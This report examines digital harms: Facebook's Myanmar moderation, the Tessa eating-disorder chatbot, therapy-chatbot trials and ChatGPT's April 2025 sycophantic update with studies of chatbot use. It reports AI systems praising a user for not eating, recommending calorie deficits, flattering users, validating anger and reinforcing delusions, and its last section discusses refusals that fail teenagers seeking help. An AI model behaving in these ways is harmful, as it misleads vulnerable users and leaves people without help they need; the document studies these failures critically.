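Any ranking of these causes is a judgement, because the data needed to measure them is missing. For *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), Human Rights Myanmar tried to measure how much platforms amplify hatred, but dropped that part after months of work because the platforms disclosed too little.

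### Courts and moderation up to 2026

On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. It was the first time the court had found a state guilty of genocide, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reports that the judges held that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocidal acts. The ruling doesn't settle Facebook's share of the blame, since the court hears only cases between states, and much of that discrimination is older than Facebook.

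Section 230, the American law that largely protects websites from liability for what users post, has been an obstacle to lawsuits against Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. Two Rohingya women sued over the company's algorithms, which they say contributed to the destruction of their villages. After a ruling in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, they asked the full court to rehear the case. Meta argued that the court did not need to reconsider its reading of Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

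Meta has cut back the automatic detection that it once presented as the remedy. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced an approach with "more speech and fewer mistakes", in which automated systems would concentrate on illegal and severe violations. Human Rights Myanmar found in Meta's worldwide figures that removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. The share that Facebook itself detected fell from 95% to between 66% and 74%. Some of the drop in removals may come from fewer mistakes, as Zuckerberg intended. Meta publishes no separate figures for Myanmar, so outsiders can't tell what the change did there.

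The group's own test provides partial evidence of how Facebook moderates such posts. Between August 2025 and July 2026, its researchers collected 232 Facebook posts that they judged serious enough that international law would permit or require restricting them. More than half targeted the Rohingya. After a month, 132 of the posts had disappeared, though their authors may have deleted some of them. The researchers reported the remaining 100 from ordinary accounts. Facebook removed three, then 13 more on appeal, and left 84 online.

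Most of the rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that the system closes reports automatically when they reach a deadline. If so, Facebook still rejects complaints unread, despite all the reforms. The sample isn't representative, though, and there is no comparable sample from before 2025, so it can't show whether moderation in Myanmar has become worse.

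The danger has also spread to countries where Rohingya have fled. In October 2026, attackers threw petrol bombs at a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, after two clips that seemed to show young Rohingya insulting Malays and challenging them to a fight went viral on Facebook. Police believe the clips triggered the attack. One man who appears in the clips says someone misused his photo, according to New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026). Filters built for Burmese are little help against videos made for Malay speakers.

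### Advice the company already had

Outside experts brought their knowledge of Myanmar directly to Facebook before the army's campaign, so the company didn't have to search the literature for it. Susan Benesch, head of the Dangerous Speech Project, which studies speech that makes violence more likely, helped the activists get a hearing at the company in early 2014, more than three years before the campaign. Schissler and Madden presented evidence from Myanmar at its headquarters the following year.

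Facebook heard the warnings and did little. Its staff tended to attribute the problem to users who lacked digital literacy or didn't report enough, while activists kept saying that organised groups were behind the hate. Mia Garlick, its policy director for the region, later admitted to Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond" to activists and academics. Although ignorance explains why the slur list caught posts about lentils, it can't explain why Facebook had only two reviewers for the whole country after two years of warnings.

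Facebook's response in 2018 is the best available indication of what it could have done earlier. Within a year it had hired dozens of Burmese speakers, begun converting Zawgyi text to Unicode, banned senior officers and removed networks of military Pages. Hiring and bans required no new science, and if Facebook had acted on the warnings in 2015, it would probably have removed much more hate speech by August 2017. This might have prevented some local violence, particularly riots like the one in Mandalay, where one false rumour led to two deaths within days, but it is unlikely to have stopped the army.

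One flaw in Facebook's reporting system would have taken almost no work to fix. When people reported a photo, the button was labeled "report post", but the reviewer received only the picture. If the threat was in the caption, the reviewer might see just a smiling face and reject the report. Activists raised this in 2014, after Facebook had refused for weeks to remove a post calling an aid worker a traitor. The Myanmar Internet Project estimates that the wording misdirected hundreds of thousands of reports around the world before Facebook corrected it in mid-2020.

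## Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot that psychologists designed and others changed

Facebook mostly ignored the expert advice it received on Myanmar, whereas psychologists who specialise in eating disorders designed Tessa, a chatbot for preventing them. They read thousands of its conversations to find faults and tested it in a randomized controlled trial. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit that helped fund the work, then offered Tessa to the public, but took it down on 30 May 2023 because it had been giving weight-loss advice.

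### Prepared replies and generated ones

Tessa delivered a version of Student Bodies, an online programme that uses cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to question the thoughts that keep a problem going. The programme targets two known risk factors for eating disorders: worry about weight and shape, and the belief that one should be thin. Participants had done better when a trained moderator encouraged them, but that took over 45 minutes of the moderator's time, according to The Hospitalist (2022). The researchers hoped a chatbot could provide some of that encouragement much more cheaply. They wrote an introduction and eight conversations, on subjects such as exercise and critical comments, and X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, ran them on its software.

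This version of Tessa was scripted, or "rule-based", meaning that it chose from replies somebody had written beforehand. A scripted chatbot sends a question, checks the answer for certain keywords or for its tone, and sends the reply its rules prescribe. A generative chatbot, such as ChatGPT, composes a new reply each time. If a user asks whether it's all right to skip lunch, and nobody has written a reply about lunch, a scripted chatbot can only reply that it doesn't know and repeat its question. A generative chatbot will usually answer, with a reply that no human has read beforehand.

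*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reviews 52,129 messages from 2,409 users and shows that scripts can still go badly wrong. When Tessa asked people when they had felt best about their bodies, one answered that it was when they were underweight and could see their bones. The prepared reply began, "It is awesome that you can recognize a moment when you felt confident". When Tessa asked another user for a small healthy eating goal, the user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa suggested a pat on the back for the hard work.

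Neither reply would have alarmed a psychologist who read it on its own, but each was harmful as a response to what the user had written. The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and made more use of a feature in X2AI's software that classified answers as positive, negative or unsure. The new reply to "Don't eat" thanked the user for thinking about the question, which no longer rewarded the answer but still didn't challenge it.

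*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that this feature means Tessa was never truly rule-based, and cites Tessa's inappropriate replies as evidence. The label is debatable, and Chan and colleagues themselves call Tessa a hybrid. But the software only helped choose between prepared replies. The misplaced praise came from the script, and the researchers used the software to fix it.

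The team had made many of its changes by 10 March 2020. About half of the messages, 26,305 lines, date from then onward, and the reviewers found only a few minor errors in them. They were judging their own work and had no fixed standard for what counted as an error. An earlier abstract by Chan and colleagues also reported no evidence that the repairs were associated with better outcomes for users.

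### What the trial found

Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use Tessa (352 women) or join a waiting list (348). The women's average age was 21, and the researchers followed them for six months.

| Outcome | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about weight and shape | d = −0.20 | d = −0.19 |
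| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | d = −0.29 | no significant difference |
| Odds of remaining free of an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and a negative number favours Tessa. The benefit was small. At d = −0.20, a randomly chosen woman from the chatbot group had about a 56% chance of improving more than a randomly chosen woman from the waiting list; 50% would mean no effect. Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or the belief that one ought to be thin.

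The odds look more impressive. If 85% of the women on the waiting list had stayed free of an eating disorder for six months, odds 2.13 times as high would mean about 92% in the chatbot group. But it's a little strange that such small changes in the risk factors would prevent so many cases, and the odds ratio is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.26 to 3.59. C. Barr Taylor, the senior investigator, told The Hospitalist that the result was a surprise.

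Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist on NEDA's research advisory council, pointed out in the same article that comparing Tessa with a waiting list can only show whether it is better than nothing. A leaflet with the same advice might have worked just as well. Still, few of the systems in the other cases had a comparable test before release.

### The helpline closes

NEDA had run a helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in its last full year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. On 31 March 2023, its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told the volunteers that NEDA would close the helpline and "begin to pivot" to Tessa. The helpline's staff had unionised. Fortune (2023) reports that former workers called the closure blatantly anti-union, while NEDA said the union had nothing to do with it and blamed longer waits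 and the legal liability of having volunteers handle a growing number of calls.

Tessa was a poor replacement for the helpline, whatever the reason. "It's not an open-ended tool for you to talk to," said Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who led the trial. It was also a prevention programme. When screening people for their study, the researchers excluded anyone who already seemed to have an eating disorder and gave them the details of NEDA's helpline. By early 2022, NEDA was planning to offer Tessa to people who screened positive for a disorder as well as those at risk, and a year later it closed the helpline. In June 2023, Thompson said the two decisions were separate and that NEDA had never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection.

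### Who knew about the upgrade

In 2022 Cass added what its founder, Michiel Rauws, called an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI. From then on, Tessa could write replies that no psychologist had seen. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) sets out what each party said about this and about two earlier complaints:

| Event | NEDA | Cass | The researchers |
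|---|---|---|---|
| Generative feature, 2022 | Cass never told NEDA, which would have refused | NEDA's contract included it | Their version used only prepared replies |
| Advice about "healthy" snacks, October 2022 | Passed on the complaint | The text was prepared, not generated | They didn't write it |
| Unsuitable generated reply, early 2023 | Thompson didn't know of it | NEDA reported it and Cass dealt with it | No comment reported |

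NEDA and Cass could both be telling the truth about the upgrade. A contract can cover software improvements without anyone at the charity realising that these include letting the chatbot generate its own answers. If Rauws is right about early 2023, somebody at NEDA had seen a bad generated reply before the public complaints, whether or not they knew what had produced it.

The snack advice may have a similar explanation. Tessa told a user to choose fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips", which the eating-disorder specialist who reported it considered a clear case of diet culture. X2AI's platform already had its own ready-made modules, so the company could have written this text without the researchers. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would fit both Rauws's statement that the text was prepared and Fitzsimmons-Craft's statement that her team hadn't prepared it.

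Fitzsimmons-Craft seems not to have known about the upgrade. After reading the 2023 conversations, she suggested the cause was "some kind of error or bug in the system or a feature", according to WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*.

### Why ordinary diet advice was dangerous

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in May 2023. She asked for healthy eating tips and asked whether she could lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder", according to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*. Tessa said yes and recommended a daily calorie deficit and losing one to two pounds a week. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that Tessa also recommended measuring body fat, and that NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's complaint,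 then deleted its statement when the evidence supported the complaint. NEDA disabled the chatbot less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

Weight-loss targets and calorie counting can become part of the illness for someone with an eating disorder, though many doctors would give an overweight patient similar advice. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who told Tessa that she hated her body, also got a reply about healthy, sustainable weight loss. In KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*, she said that the focus on losing weight "is really what fuels the eating disorder". A person can also have a dangerous disorder without mentioning it, and Tessa couldn't detect whether a user was already underweight.

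The advice also contradicted Tessa's programme, which tried to make women worry less about their weight. The psychologists had built it around this risk, so Tessa's script already contained the relevant knowledge when the new feature generated the opposite advice.

The public reports establish that Tessa gave dangerous advice to the kind of person it was supposed to help. They come from people who knew enough to recognise the danger, and none documents a user who became ill because of Tessa. The advice was a direct impact on Tessa's users. Tessa also indirectly affected people who would have called NEDA's helpline after it closed, but only to the extent that the chatbot made it easier for NEDA to close the helpline.

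### Therabot: clinicians and generated replies

Nicholas Jacobson, last author on the Tessa trial, also led the best-known attempt to build a generative chatbot for therapy, Therabot. His team at Dartmouth College began work on it in 2019 and trained it on conversations that followed good therapeutic practice. Psychologists and psychiatrists advised the team throughout.

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues published *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* in NEJM AI in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted users to talk, and for another four they could use it without prompts. Users spent about six hours on it in total.

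Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, and anxiety symptoms fell by 31% among those with anxiety. Among users at risk of an eating disorder, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%, significantly more than among people on the waiting list, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*.

The percentages compare users with themselves at the start, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. People often sign up for a study when they feel especially bad, and many then get better without help. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports large average falls in depression and anxiety among 299 adults in a pilot of another purpose-built model, from the company Slingshot AI. The pilot had no control group, and the researchers classed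 57% of the participants as "non-responding".

Therabot's trial did have a control group, which makes it much stronger evidence. But the people in that group were on a waiting list, so they knew they were getting no treatment, and some may have put off looking for other help. We can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from CBT, from having something to talk to, or from being in the treatment group. Jacobson called the results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy", but the trial didn't assign any participants to a human therapist.

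The researchers also checked Therabot's conversations and stood ready to step in if a user was in danger or the software gave a bad reply. They say they didn't have to step in often. The trial therefore tested a chatbot that clinicians supervised, and it might be less safe if a company removed them. Michael Heinz, the first author, said that no generative AI was ready to work "fully autonomously" in mental health.

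The team has been consistent about this. In August 2026, Therabot was still available only in research studies, and Heinz couldn't say when or whether it would reach the market (Valley News, 2026). He and Jacobson have a financial interest in the outcome, because they have founded a company to release it eventually (Dartmouth, *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*, 2026).

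### Purpose-built chatbots against real alternatives

To find out whether psychological knowledge improves a chatbot, researchers have to compare the chatbot with one designed without it. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They tested ChatMind, an app whose developers had instructed a generative model to follow solution-focused therapy. In short, structured sessions, the user names a problem and works toward a small practical step. For three weeks, 44 people used ChatMind, 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 did neither.

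Depression scores on the main questionnaire fell by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT, compared with using neither. The researchers found no significant difference between the two chatbots on any measure. In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group.

This trial is the most relevant one, and its result is discouraging for anyone who expects a therapeutic design to help. It isn't decisive, because the researchers planned for only enough participants to detect a very large effect, and the participants were not in psychiatric treatment. ChatGPT's training text also presumably included some about therapy, so the trial didn't compare a chatbot with psychological knowledge to one without any. Three weeks is also too short to test for the harm that general-purpose chatbots have done to some people over months of use.

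A smaller trial from November 2026 gives the specialised design more support. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, assigned 45 students to a chatbot that taught mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a general chatbot or a static web page. Students kept up the practice in 71% of weeks with the specialised chatbot, 53% with the web page and 42% with the general chatbot. Students' messages also became more positively worded with the specialised chatbot than with the general one. That might mean they felt better, or only that the exercises led them to write more cheerfully. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to establish a clinical benefit.

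The pooled evidence follows the same pattern. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a 2026 review of trials with university students, found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations compared with little or no treatment. When chatbots were compared with other conversational programs, the estimate favored the other programs by 0.17 standard deviations, but it came from only two comparisons and was too uncertain to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

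Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a separate analysis of 20 trials of generative chatbots. The analysis found that the chatbots reduced depression by only 0.21 standard deviations, which was no longer significant under a stricter statistical method, and found no significant effect on anxiety. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias. The evidence for purpose-built chatbots therefore comes mainly from comparisons with waiting lists, including *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being chatbot across several institutions.

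### Was Tessa safe because it could say so little?

A simple explanation of what happened with Tessa is that experts made a safe chatbot and a company broke it by changing it without them. Another is that the original was safe mostly because it could send only prepared sentences. Such a program won't recommend a calorie deficit unless somebody has written that advice into the script, whether or not that person is a psychologist.

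Fitzsimmons-Craft said after the scandal that her team had used prepared replies because AI "isn't ready for this population". But the 2022 paper on Tessa's design gives a more practical reason, that most researchers can't afford to develop a generative chatbot. It also suggests using the transcripts to build an AI-driven version if the scripted one proved effective. So Tessa's safety was due at least partly to a small budget.

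But the rival explanation doesn't account for everything. When Tessa was fully scripted, it praised a user for not eating, and psychologists and their students caught this by reading the transcripts. If Rauws is right that the snack advice was prepared text, then a script that somebody else wrote also produced diet talk. Limiting what a chatbot can say prevents some harm, but somebody still has to know which sentences are dangerous for these users.

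Experience with Therabot suggests that clinicians can supervise a generative chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders, at least for eight weeks. Other teams have stayed with scripts. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a rule-based chatbot open to the public in both countries, and TrialX lists a project to adapt Tessa's programme for 13- to 17-year-olds. Nobody has yet compared scripted and generative chatbots for eating disorders under the same level of expert supervision. That experiment would separate the effect of the type of chatbot from the effect of supervision.

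Consulting the psychologists about the upgrade would probably have prevented the weight-loss advice. They could have told Cass not to use the new feature for questions about food and weight, or tested it with what their own users had said. Even if they had approved the feature, regular reviews would have given them a good chance of catching the problem before Maxwell did. NEDA and Cass said they fixed individual replies after complaints, which depends on users recognising bad advice and reporting it.

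Reviewing users' messages would not have taken much staff time. The original team spent at most 60 hours reading the messages of 2,409 users. At that rate, reading all the messages from 70,000 users a year, as many as the helpline had, would take about 1,740 hours, roughly one full-time job. In January 2022, the year Cass made its upgrade, Chan and colleagues published a recommendation to continue the reviews even after a chatbot was "finalized", because a later change could introduce new faults.

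## ChatGPT's flattering update and the effects of long chatbot use

Tessa started giving diet advice after its company added a feature that the psychologists behind the chatbot seem not to have known about. OpenAI, by contrast, knew that some of its own testers had doubts about the version of ChatGPT it released in April 2025. That version praised people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

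Most of the evidence about the update comes from OpenAI. The company published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, and a longer, franker one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

### Five days in April

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and about 500 million people used the chatbot each week. OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

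The update praised users excessively. More seriously, according to OpenAI's second account, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had gone through four kinds of checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
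| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of real users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some found it slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, prohibits sycophancy. Some of its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

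The "expert testers" in OpenAI's account were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well. The company doesn't mention any psychologists among them. Some testers worried about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these vague concerns against good metrics. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call."

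The first account left out the testers' doubts and attributed the episode to the company's focus on short-term feedback, which makes it look like a technical mistake. The second account shows that the company also decided to release the update despite those doubts.

### How rewarding approval produces flattery

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further with reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's description, this works roughly as follows:

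1. The model writes replies to a prompt.
2. Several reward signals score each reply, for example on whether it is correct, helpful and safe.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones and less likely to write replies like the low-scoring ones.
4. The process repeats with many other prompts.

The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means the answer was wrong, but people also tend to press thumbs-up when a reply agrees with them.

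Suppose a user wants to stop speaking to a sister who forgot their birthday, and asks ChatGPT whether that's reasonable. Here are invented scores for two possible replies:

| Reply | Main score | Approval score |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you deserve better" | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "Talk to her first" | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If the developers combine the two scores with a weight w, the reward is:

reward = w × main score + (1 − w) × approval score

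With w at 0.8, the flattering reply scores 0.48 and the more useful one 0.68, so training discourages flattery. With w at 0.3, the flattering reply scores 0.68 and the more useful one 0.63, so training encourages it. The two replies tie at w = 0.4. Developers can therefore make a chatbot flattering without intending to, simply by giving approval too much weight. Because training repeats the adjustment many times, a small advantage for flattering replies can turn into a habit.

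OpenAI hasn't published its weights, but its explanation has the same form. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Besides the thumbs-up data, the changes involved fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so the thumbs-up data probably contributed but hasn't been shown to be the only cause.

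In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure, an idea Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955. A thumbs-up measures how someone felt just after reading a reply. That works quite well for a recipe but poorly for advice about a quarrel, where the best answer may be one the user doesn't want to hear.

### What one flattering conversation does

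Chatbots commonly flatter their users, and the April update was an extreme case. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did.

One of their collections came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human figure was 0% only because the researchers had selected posts with that verdict.

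The figures for the other two collections leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed the action nor clearly objected to it, and these were the majority. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the median model took a clear side only 885 times. When the models did take a side, they were much more likely than people to approve.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. These are the differences that the sycophantic version made, in points on a seven-point scale:

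| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for people's own conflicts, which is the most realistic test, but a half-point change after one short conversation is still substantial. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters after criticism and 50% after flattery.

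Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered participants' trust in it but did not significantly change how much flattery influenced them. A friendlier tone didn't change the effect on their judgement either, so making a chatbot sound colder probably wouldn't solve the problem. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain their influence.

The experiments compare a chatbot that endorses the user with one that disapproves, and have no neutral condition. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. And although the paper's title says sycophancy "promotes dependence", the researchers measured trust and how likely people said they were to use the same chatbot again, which rose by 13%. People can plan to return to a service they like without depending on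 it.

Sycophancy can also harm people other than the user. If a sycophantic reply leads a user not to apologise to a friend, the friend is worse off. The experiments measured intentions, so they can't show how often this happens. User ratings don't capture this harm, because the friend isn't the one rating the chatbot.

### What weeks of use do

Researchers can learn little about the effects of months of use from one conversation. The best-known longer experiment is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. Each condition paired a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). They measured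 loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who spoke to the chatbot were a little less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, except when they used it heavily. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes in every condition.

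The trial doesn't establish that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and not the amount of use. They accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who had a bad month might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT was better or worse than no chatbot. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day. The trial couldn't have tested the April update, because the first version of the paper appeared before it.

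In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) ran a much larger trial, this time with a control group. They asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). The people who talked to chatbots enjoyed the conversations, but they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and had more depressive feelings. They also ate dinner alone more often and spent less time with friends and family.

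This is the strongest evidence so far that personal conversations with chatbots can make the average person slightly worse off. But researchers had asked the participants to talk to a chatbot every day, which some might never have chosen to do. The trial also can't show what caused the decline. Fréget told Osmonbekov that the conversations might in some cases prolong rumination or reinforce grievances. If so, writing about one's problems in a diary every evening might do the same, and a control group that kept diaries would help test this.

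To isolate the effect of flattery, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) kept the underlying model the same and changed only how it responded to people's views. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, many about something unwise they had done or were considering.

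Participants with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. That is about the size of Tessa's effect on worry about weight. They spent just as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but when they wanted advice, their preference for friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller. The two groups did not differ significantly in intellectual humility or in how well they felt other people understood them.

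Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling understood without effort raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Their mediation analysis fits this, since the fall in satisfaction went with a narrower gap between how well participants felt understood by the chatbot and by other people. But the researchers didn't randomise that gap, and satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, so another trial should test the explanation before anyone relies on it. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality will therefore not get rid of sycophancy.

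People also return to chatbots for companionship, with mixed results. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a two-week experiment with first-year students. Those who texted a chatbot had less negative mood than those who kept a one-sentence journal, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, so empathy in the messages apparently wasn't enough to reduce loneliness. However, Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. First-year students can easily find someone else to text, which may not be true of housebound older adults.

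Observational studies can cover longer periods, but they have trouble separating cause from effect. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, which may in turn have made them lonelier. A loop like this would also explain the pattern among heavy users in the MIT trial. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) states in its title that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less human contact, but among people who kept using their chatbots, the direct links between earlier use and later well-being were close to zero and not statistically significant.

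### Rare, severe harm and the lawsuits

A few people may suffer catastrophic harm even when the average effect is a fifth of a standard deviation. In the summer of 2025, journalists reported cases in which long conversations with chatbots seemed to have reinforced delusions, and some users were hospitalised or killed themselves. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes transcripts in which a chatbot cheerfully encouraged a user's delusions or harmful behaviour.

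Trials are too small to measure how chatbots affect people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI estimated that between 0.07% and 0.15% of weekly users had conversations that raised mental health concerns, such as signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*. That would be about one person in a trial of 981, but between 560,000 and 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported in October 2025. These figures indicate how many users in serious trouble a flattering chatbot could reach, not how many ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been ill without it. Researchers can't ethically assign suicidal people to a flattering chatbot, so the evidence has to come from individual cases.

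Some of those cases have gone to court. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with fictional personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her case to proceed, and in January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle. Neither the ruling nor the settlement established whether the chatbot caused the death.

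In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. OpenAI denies responsibility.

Both boys died before 25 April 2025, so the withdrawn update cannot have contributed to either death. If sycophancy contributed, it was the everyday kind that stayed in the product. Transcripts make these cases easier to investigate than Facebook's role in Myanmar, because they record what the system wrote to the person who was harmed. But they can't show what would have happened if the person had talked to a different chatbot, or to nobody.

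Kirgis and colleagues tested how two versions of ChatGPT responded to a user who was drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories. Another AI model played the user, and research assistants graded the replies over 20 turns. On the ordinary ChatGPT website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much sycophancy, escalation and other harmful behaviour per turn as its successor, GPT-5. But GPT-5 still flattered the simulated user and rarely pushed back.

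GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly when the team reached it through the interface for software developers, which most researchers use to test models, as it did in the version the public uses. Results from the developer interface therefore don't necessarily apply to the public version. The study had only 56 conversations, and its two graders agreed only moderately about individual turns. It measured what the chatbots wrote, and no real user was at risk.

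### When a refusal is the wrong answer

Developers can train chatbots to refuse dangerous conversations. Designers of safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, usually count a refusal as safe. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, a study led by Microsoft, argue that this can be a mistake with children. They cite earlier research on why young people don't ask for help. A teenager who finally tells someone about abuse and gets a refusal may wait even longer before trying again.

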